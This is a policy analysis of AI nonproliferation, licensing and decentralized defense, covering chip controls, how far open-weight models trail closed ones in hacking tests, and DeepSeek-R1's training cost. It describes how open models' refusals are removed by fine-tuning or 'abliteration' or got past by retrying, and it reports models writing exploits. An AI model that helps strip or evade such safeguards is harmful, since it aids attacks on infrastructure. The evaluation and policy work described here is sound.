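# Can the spread of dangerous AI be controlled? Nonproliferation and licensing as the baseline for decentralized defense

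## The claim that AI cannot be controlled and what rests on it

AI nonproliferation is policy meant to keep a dangerous AI capability from reaching more actors. Governments and companies pursue it by restricting the chips that AI models run on, the models' weights, or access to the finished product. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine what it does. Anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, require many thousands of specialized chips. Most of the worry is that AI could help people make a pathogen or break into the computers behind power grids, water plants and hospitals.

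American export controls on AI chips are the standard example of nonproliferation. Sellers need the government's permission to ship advanced chips to certain countries, and an inspector may later visit the buyer to check whether the chips are still there.

Licensing applies the same idea to the model itself by requiring a developer to get an authority's permission before training, releasing or exporting it. Nuclear reactors are already licensed this way, so a utility cannot run one until a regulator has assessed its safety. Under AI licensing, a company might have to give a newly trained model to government testers and wait for approval before publishing it.

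Decentralized defense is protection that many separate actors build at the point of attack. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known pathogens and refuse the dangerous ones, so that a terrorist with an excellent AI tutor still has nowhere to buy the material. Much of this work is hardening, which means making a target harder to attack regardless of who the attacker is or what tools they have.

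*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) places both kinds of policy on a single causal chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it harmfully, and that use causes a first harm and then a wider impact. Nonproliferation and licensing act on the first two steps, and defense acts on the rest. For example, a criminal might use a model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its designs. Even with no say over who has the model, the firm can make its staff's contact details hard to find, train people to spot such emails, let very few of them open the sensitive files, or plant false documents on its servers so that a theft does less damage.

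### The infeasibility argument

Many people who want more defense say that control is simply not available. In *You Can’t Export-Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, AI is "less like uranium and more like malware", and the sensible response is to harden the systems that people actually use. A commentary from CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, holds that export restrictions "will be ineffective in a world of bits and bytes". The researcher Stephen Casper put the word "inevitable" into the title of a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models: Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable*. Written out as premises, the argument goes like this:

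1. Control will fail. Companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Training gets cheaper. Rivals copy strong models by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Smugglers get chips past export controls.
2. Because control will fail, dangerous capabilities will reach everyone, terrorists included.
3. Because dangerous capabilities will reach everyone, effort belongs in defense, and effort spent on control is wasted.

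There are good arguments for the claim that AI cannot be controlled. Open-weight models are the hardest problem for anyone who favors control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that a developer cannot recall the weights after release, and that users can get around the built-in safeguards. The developer of a closed model can still cut a customer off, because people can reach the model only through the developer.

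Whether AI controls fail depends on what counts as failure. A control that some people get past can still reduce the problem, as a bicycle lock reduces theft, and hardly anyone who works on AI controls promises more than that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that chips check their own location and shut down if someone moves them, which is meant to reduce the number of working smuggled chips. The paper says that such features "are not intended to achieve perfect security".

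The word "everyone" obscures two quantities. The first is leakage, the share of would-be users who obtain a controlled capability despite the control. If a rule stops nine clumsy groups out of ten, leakage is one in ten. The second is the lag between a closed model first reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. During that lag the capability has not reached everyone, even if it does later.

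Even if control is imperfect, it doesn't follow that effort spent on it is wasted. That conclusion also requires showing that partial control achieves nothing of value, or that its benefits don't justify the resources it takes. Some critics argue the latter. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on keeping models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading cyber infrastructure. This is a serious argument, but evidence that controls are imperfect doesn't settle it. One would also need to know how much those controls achieved, and whether the money would otherwise have gone to infrastructure such as water utilities.

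The failure of control does nothing to show that defense will succeed, either. Both could fail.

### Why the baseline matters

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation to AI as reducing the expected harm while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Measuring the benefit of any defensive policy requires holding something fixed as a baseline, which is what would happen without the policy. For decentralized defense, the baseline is how well central control would work if somebody tried it.

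The number of attacks a defensive program prevents depends on how well controls work. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a hundred groups would attempt an attack if they had a certain capability, and one attempt in ten would succeed. A hardening program halves the success rate. If all hundred groups get the capability, the program reduces successful attacks from ten to five. If controls keep eighty of the groups from getting it, the program reduces successful attacks from two to one, preventing a fifth as many for the same cost. An advocate of defense who assumes that controls achieve nothing is therefore, perhaps unintentionally, using the baseline that makes defense look most valuable.

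But better control can also make the defensive program more valuable, because without a delay much of the hardening would come too late. If the hardening takes two years to install and the capability spreads in six months, attackers have eighteen months before the defenses are ready. If controls hold the capability back for two years, the defenses are ready when it spreads. Which effect is bigger depends on how leaky controls are and how long they hold. These are empirical questions, so the infeasibility claim needs checking before anyone builds a defensive strategy on it.

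### Keeping capabilities from rogue actors

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their strategy covers deterring rival superpowers, economic and military competitiveness, and nonproliferation. The nonproliferation part has the narrower aim of stopping "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states.

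Their plan has three layers. The first, compute security, treats advanced chips the way governments treat enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a license naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, and officials would visit data centers to count the chips. A chip can also estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometers from the delay of signals to known landmarks, which is enough to tell whether it is in the right country, and it could stop working without a periodic cryptographic signature from its supplier. The second layer, information security, guards model weights against theft and against insiders who would leak them on principle. The third, AI safeguards, stops a model from helping an attacker who reaches it through its developer. The developer would train the model to refuse such requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and verify customers' identities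 so that a virologist can get answers that are withheld from anonymous accounts.

They don't think a company can keep its weights from a determined superpower, and they don't recommend trying, because the attempt would take years and drive out the foreign researchers on whom American labs depend. They worry less about theft by China than about publication, and they want an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. They are also doubtful about licensing developers. They argue that good practice changes every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up, so they would rather make developers presumptively liable for part of the damage when someone uses a model to cause a catastrophe. Their core position therefore doesn't depend on licensing being workable or on keeping weights from Chinese spies.

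People who favor limiting access to dangerous AI doubt that defense alone is enough, because they think attackers have the advantage where it matters most. A cure takes far longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Infrastructure operators leave known software flaws open for years, sometimes because the system can never be switched off and sometimes because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. If attackers do have this advantage, wide access to the same AI helps them more than it helps defenders, and limiting access is the main option left.

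### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts the danger that Hendrycks and colleagues describe but rejects their remedy. Her objection starts from the fact that the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it.

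Policy can therefore target either the frontier or a fixed capability. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems of the moment, whatever they can do. A fixed-capability target covers any system that reaches a given level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making smallpox, however little that level costs to reach. Regulators can monitor the frontier because training there requires enormous clusters of chips that only a few organizations can afford. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the task, and such a model takes less hardware each year.

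Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective. Toner estimates that AI tasks that first require a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

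This partly explains why informed people flatly disagree about chips. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its performance on standard tests, and conclude that restricting compute restricts what rogue actors can do. That looks sound as a claim about who can reach the frontier, but it doesn't follow that a group without many chips will still lack today's dangerous capability in three years. Toner similarly argues that export controls are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build a giant cluster.

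Toner would instead use what she calls the *adaptation buffer*, the time between foreseeing a dangerous capability and its becoming widely available. During that time, governments could extend DNA-order screening, stockpile protective equipment, build the capacity to make vaccines quickly, and help infrastructure operators rework their security. (Toner is not a specialist in biology or cybersecurity and offers the list only as a sketch.) The buffer gets longer if people foresee the capability sooner, which is partly why companies run trials to measure how much a model helps novices with dangerous biology. It also gets longer if the capability spreads later, so Toner wants some control, with companies keeping new frontier models closed for a while and open equivalents following months or years afterward.

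So Toner does not support the full infeasibility argument. Toner complains that opponents of nonproliferation in the open-source community tend to stop once they have shown that strict control would be draconian and ineffective, without addressing the danger itself. Supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed in conversation, often turn out to want a delay of a year or two. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how long to delay proliferation, though people argue as if it were about principle.

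Toner also admits that the buffer may be too short, because somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators might be very hard to reform. The argument does not cover the risk that AI systems escape human control, where Toner has much less faith in adaptation.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, apply the idea to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its Mythos model only to a small group of organizations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. They support the restriction but worry about what happens while it is in place. They compare it to China's "zero Covid" policy, which allowed two years of nearly normal life at home but ended in a wave of deaths because the vaccines were weaker and too few old people had taken them. Access to a strong model does little for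 a hospital with nobody to install the patches. They also note that the delay postpones useful products and keeps outsiders from checking a company's claims about a model they cannot use.

### Resilience first

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on the price of control. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on one chokepoint. If society has put its faith there and someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the protection goes all at once, and nothing stands behind it. Resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, spreads the protection over many places. (Whether brittleness really makes partial control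 a bad bet is a matter for "Expected harm when controls leak".)

They say nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive, even with the great advantage that weapons require a physical material that is hard to do without. They see no equivalent in AI, where the techniques are public and capable adversaries can match the most advanced models within months. A government that wanted to enforce nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary paid access to capable ones, and would end up with a licensing system and standing authority over what researchers may publish. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where those measures would stop.

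Kapoor and Narayanan cite cybersecurity as evidence that resilience works. Tools that feed a program random inputs until it breaks have for years been better than people at finding bugs, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted these tools, helped by better access to their own code, and software became safer. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because software makers can send a fix to millions of users overnight and nobody can update human immune systems that way. For biology, they argue instead that an attack requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill as well as information, so society can intervene at those points without controlling AI.

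They make two concessions that are important to the infeasibility argument. The first is that short delays can help by giving defenders time to prepare, and they place voluntary testing before release low on their scale of extraordinary measures. The second is that resilience requires more of government than control does, because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They describe the American federal government as not very good at any of this. One could object that if control is infeasible because governments are clumsy, a defense that depends on hundreds of separate bodies acting competently is also less likely to work.

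### Defensive acceleration and the case against relying on it

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, prefers defense for a different reason, which is that he sees central authorities as a source of risk. In *d/acc*, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, Buterin (2025) explains his philosophy as building technologies that favor defense over offense without handing more power to central authorities. He expects that militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe and that any safety law would exempt them. Somebody who thinks this way would want decentralized defense even if central control worked perfectly, so this argument depends less on the claim that AI cannot be controlled.

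Still, Buterin accepts a good deal of control. He would first make users and the companies that deploy or develop AI legally liable, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give those owners a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he would accept a mechanism for cutting the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so that no government could quietly exempt its own chips.

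That is more drastic central control than anything Toner proposes. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps to buy time for something sturdier, on the rule of thumb that what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027*, written six months later, takes the same approach. It still favors slowing down superintelligent AI, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, but argues that defense should lean toward "armor the sheep" and away from "hunt down all the wolves".

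Buterin guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission of airborne disease by a factor of four, prompt warning of infection by a factor of three, and a primed immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of eighteen, which Buterin thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The estimate assumes that nearly everyone adopts the measures. Buterin calls the argument speculative and says that it does not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules), which immune systems might fail to recognize.

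Supporters of nonproliferation reply that hardening fails unless something also limits who gets the most powerful models. Defenders need an answer to every weapon that an advanced AI could design cheaply, because an attacker needs only one that works. It would take remarkable luck for every such weapon to have an affordable, decentralized answer. Release is also irreversible, and even if good defenses are possible, somebody has to hold the models back during the time it takes to install those defenses everywhere. Policing the ingredients of weapons may not be easier, since watching every laboratory on Earth for mirror life could require more enforcement than restricting the AI.

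The point about timing is hard to dispute, and Toner and Buterin more or less accept it. The point about unlimited weapons depends on a forecast about what AI will be able to design and how cheaply anyone could then build it. Those who make the reply also acknowledge that as training gets cheaper, a government would have to keep widening its surveillance to enforce the limits. Toner illustrates the same problem with uranium in the soil, but they would accept the added surveillance and Toner would not.

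### What to ask of each case

No source here, except possibly the think-tank commentaries, treats control as worthless. They disagree about how much control achieves, how long it lasts and what its drawbacks are. The record includes eight cases to which these questions apply. Six come from AI: the lag of open-weight models, the falling cost of AI, which DeepSeek-R1 made famous, the distillation of American models by Chinese companies, chip export controls, the restricted release of Mythos, and attempts at licensing. The other two, nuclear weapons and encryption, are older.

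- What did the control cover? Chips are bulky and countable, weights fit on a few drives, and an idea fits in someone's head.
- Whom did its designers want to stop? A rule that China evades may still stop a cult.
- How much leaked? For chips, analysts often count in H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip.
- How long did it hold, and did anybody use the time?
- Why did it fail where it did?

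The last question has three possible answers. Technical infeasibility means that no available measure would have worked. Political infeasibility means that a workable measure existed, but nobody could get the agreement or the law it needed. Self-inflicted infeasibility means that the people who could have controlled the capability chose not to, as when a company publishes its own weights.

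## Open-weight models and how far they trail the best closed ones

The argument that control is infeasible relies most on open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall them. If the developer later learns that its model can help someone build a weapon, it can delete the files from its web page, but the copies on other people's machines will still work.

How much restricting the best closed models would achieve depends on how long open-weight models take to match them, ranging from almost nothing if the lag is ten days to a great deal if it is ten years. Most recent measurements put the lag between three and ten months.

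### What a developer gives up by publishing

The developer of a closed model can filter requests, cut off customers, watch for misuse, repair a safeguard after somebody gets around it, or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses all these options, as the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. The institute (AISI) is a British government body that has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023.

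The remaining safeguards are those trained into the weights, chiefly a tendency to decline harmful requests. A user can remove that tendency by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on new examples) or by "abliteration" (finding the internal activity that produces refusals and editing it out). Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that users can also weaken a model's safeguards accidentally while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

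Often an attacker doesn't need to remove a model's safeguards. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a leading open model from a Chinese company. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw to gain access to a system. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused AISI's requests, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

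Developers also attach terms of use to their weights. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, requires some businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement, but TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that those conditions don't apply to internal use. Such terms may influence a law-abiding company, but a ransomware gang running its own copy has no reason to comply.

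Open weights help defenders too. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone, and researchers can study how it works internally. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Starting and stopping the clock

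To measure the lag, an analyst picks a test score and counts the days from when a closed model first reaches it to when an open model does. OpenAI released its closed model o1-preview on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, reached several of the same scores on January 20, 2025, so the lag at those scores was 130 days. Analysts repeat this for many scores on many tests and average the results.

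Defenders would most like to know how long it will take for an open-weight model to match today's best closed one. Nobody can know that until it happens, so analysts usually report how long ago closed models first reached the level of today's best open model. The two figures agree if open and closed models both improve steadily. They diverge when a closed model makes an unusually large advance, because past catch-up times are a poor guide to how hard that advance will be to copy. Averaging only the completed catch-ups doesn't solve the problem, since that leaves out the scores that open models are taking longest to reach.

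The lag also changes from day to day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open models with the best publicly available closed ones on a single index of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By December 3, no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day and drops when someone publishes a stronger open model, so two careful analysts measuring it a month apart can get different answers.

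### AISI's hacking tests

AISI published its first public analysis of the lag in July 2026. It tested two models that, when released, looked likely to be the best open-weight models at hacking: DeepSeek V4-Pro (April) and GLM-5.2 (June).

One set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking a piece of cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen were within reach of a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suited someone with one to three years' experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

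The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish without human help. The range AISI describes most fully, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

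From these results, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. AISI considers the evidence for the seven-month end weaker because it has few ranges and can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long plan.

The open models were also cheaper at advertised prices. A full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At about a seventieth of the Opus price, an attacker using DeepSeek V4-Pro could afford many failed attempts. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so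 real costs may vary.

AISI lists several limits to its results. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably understated their abilities slightly. The results cover only cybersecurity, not biology or any other field. The cyber ranges have no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI said it could not predict from its July figures whether open models would repeat them.

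Early tests suggest that Kimi K3 trails the best closed models in cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of an attack called "The Last Ones" on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

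The agencies had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 attempted all of this despite its own safeguards. An attacker may therefore prefer a clearly weaker open model because it will attempt the task.

By the end of the year, an open model had surpassed the level of the April jumps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security. Kimi's weights had come out in November, about five months after Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held, while the hacking ability available to everyone had increased.

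### Why the figures differ

Other groups have measured the lag with different tests and rules. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's approach to hacking alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks models can complete. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to the closed models it most resembled. Another comparison used 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones, and measured the lag separately for each score.

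| Measurement | What it covers | Published | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, 2023 to October 2025 | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | May 2026 | 4 |
| 17 benchmarks | Public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| 17 benchmarks | Private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | July 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | July 2026 | 4 |
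| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | December 2026 | 3 |

Estimates of the lag disagree partly because they define catching up differently. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly resampled its benchmark results at random and recalculated the index. It counted an open model as caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This generous rule gives a lag of four months. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher gives a lag of six months from the same data.

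Mozilla's figure depends on how fast closed models improve. The length of task they can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Mozilla also finds that open models double faster, every 3.9 months, which would shrink the lag if both trends continued.

The estimated lag depends more on which tests are used than on how the lag is calculated. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* averages four benchmarks and finds that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, more than a year after GPT-3.5 Turbo came out. Raschka's index puts the same Llama model just 71 days behind. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows the field closely, estimates in *What comes next with open models* that the lag has been 6 to 18 months throughout the history of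 open models, which is longer than nearly every figure in the table.

Public tests overstate the abilities of open models more than those of closed ones. Developers of open models may tune them to tests they can see, or the questions may leak into the training data. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on two software engineering tests. On the public one, SWE-Bench Verified, the model scored 75.3% against 81.0% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 41.7% against 78.0%. The public test is easier, which narrows the gap between scores, but that probably doesn't explain why the gap was 6 points there and 36 on PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on the private test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

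Private tests can exaggerate the gap as well. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights, running the model on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results. I trust the longer lag estimates from private tests more as a measure of general ability, but AISI's direct tests are the better guide to hacking ability.

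The evidence is mixed on whether open models trail further in hacking than in general capability. Epoch's work suggests they do, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by six months in general capability and four in hacking. The trend is also unclear, since the lag AISI measured narrowed between 2025 and 2026 while the lag Epoch measured widened slightly.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

Nearly all these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available to customers. Its developer had it earlier, sometimes by months, and may never sell its best model. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August. The published lag would be four months, although the company's actual lead was seven months.

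The gap is larger when models with restricted access are included. In CAISI's results on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, by 17 points and Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use, by 36. Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that the lead may be larger than public comparisons show because some models are unreleased.

A longer hidden lead helps defenders only if somebody uses it. A bank can't use an unreleased model, but the company that built it can study it and warn people about what is coming. Toner's adaptation buffer can therefore be longer than the published lag, because it begins when people foresee a capability, which can be before they can buy it.

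A model that trails the best closed ones can still do harm. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The attacks required only one click from the victim, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, judges in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the open model GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold Mythos Preview had set in April. Lambert thinks people overestimated what would follow when an open model reached that level, and argued earlier in the autumn that there was little public sign that much had changed. Then came a rush of serious software flaws that people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by the argument, but is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is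 the right word. A few weeks of experience can't tell us much either way, especially while attackers are still learning to use the model.

### Building safeguards into the weights

A developer could in principle publish a model whose protections survive modification. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 tried two main ways to do this. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make refusals hard to undo, but further training has usually undone them. Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it and cannot reveal it even if the refusals are undone.

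Filtering training data has held up better, at least for specialist knowledge such as how to work with a dangerous pathogen. An attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which takes expertise that many would-be attackers lack. But someone who already has the right documents can paste them into a question. Filtering also looks less promising for hacking, because breaking software takes many of the same skills as writing it. AISI believes that no current approach guarantees safety, though several could reduce the risk, especially together.

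According to Maier (2026), Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. This suggests that reducing one skill leaves a good deal of hacking ability in place. It doesn't show that the reduction failed, because a range tests a long attack with many parts, not exploit-writing alone. People with the weights may also be able to train the missing skill back in.

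### How few companies decide

Very few companies can choose to publish a leading model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 key open-weight releases from eight companies between February 2023 and August 2026. All four of the 2026 entries are from Z.ai or Moonshot.

Companies also change their policies on releasing weights. Meta did more than anyone to establish open weights, with four of the first seven releases on Lambert's list. In April 2026 it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own service, yet by October Lambert named Muse alongside Llama as an open-weight family in a lecture. Alibaba published its Qwen3 models in 2025 but kept the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max closed, and it also kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed the following spring. OpenAI, which sells closed models, published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that a major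 American lab had returned to open weights over the summer, and that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it (such proposals are covered in "Attempts to license advanced AI models").

By Raschka's figures, on December 3 the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the closed frontier and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. As a rough estimate, then, the lag would have been almost three months longer if every Chinese developer had kept its weights private. A week earlier, the lag without Chinese models would have been longer still, because Amazon published Ergo only on December 1. If just one company had withheld its weights, the lag would have grown much less, since a rival's open model was usually close behind. CAISI had already noted in its evaluation of an earlier Kimi model that the number of Chinese companies at the open-weight frontier was growing.

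## DeepSeek-R1 and the falling cost of matching a given capability

The number of companies that can publish a leading model depends partly on how much it costs to train one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best. American stock prices fell sharply, and people began to say that a frontier model could now be trained for a few million dollars. If that were true, restricting the handful of companies with giant computing clusters would soon achieve little, because thousands of other organizations could afford to train a frontier model too.

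The headlines exaggerated how cheap R1 was. But Toner is right that the cost of matching any given model falls very fast.

### What R1 matched and what it cost

Like OpenAI's o1, R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek published scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably still the better model, since companies tend to publish results that favor their own products, but considered the two comparable for most uses.

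DeepSeek trained R1 in two stages. The first was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek had already done this for V3, which it released in December 2024. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tried many math and coding problems, and training made the kinds of answer that succeeded more likely.

DeepSeek disclosed enough about V3 for outsiders to estimate the compute used to train it. Pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1 added roughly 6 × 10^23, for a total of about 4 × 10^24. OpenAI has published no such details for o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25, which assumes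 that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute. If that is right, R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1.

Pretraining used about 2.7 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and reinforcement learning cost perhaps $1 million more. Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true cost. Epoch AI found that implausible and thought the figure was, if anything, high for a model of this design, because the chips achieved only about 23% of their theoretical speed.

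People misunderstood the $6 million figure. It covers chip time for the final training runs but not experiments, salaries or overhead. Experiments cost the most, because AI companies spend most of their compute finding out what works. Someone with $6 million and no research team therefore could not have made R1.

The price to customers was misleading too. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output and OpenAI charged $60, but Epoch AI attributes most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin. Epoch also guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American companies in training efficiency. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek says that R1's success did not depend on training with rivals' outputs, though American companies have accused Chinese companies of training later models that way (see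 "Distillation of American models by Chinese companies").

### The cost of a fixed capability

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. V3's design shows one way to improve it. The model has 671 billion parameters, most of them in blocks called experts, and it sends each token to only a few of them. This gives it the capacity of a very large model while doing only about as much arithmetic as a model an eighteenth of its size. Meta's Llama 3 70B, which lacks many of V3's improvements, took about twice as much compute to train and scores well below it.

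Chips also deliver more computation per dollar over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the two trends and gives an early example. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

If both trends are steady, the cost of a fixed capability after *t* years is

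C(t) = C(0) / (a × h)^t

where C(0) is the cost when somebody first achieves it, *a* is the yearly gain from algorithms and *h* is the yearly gain in computing per dollar.

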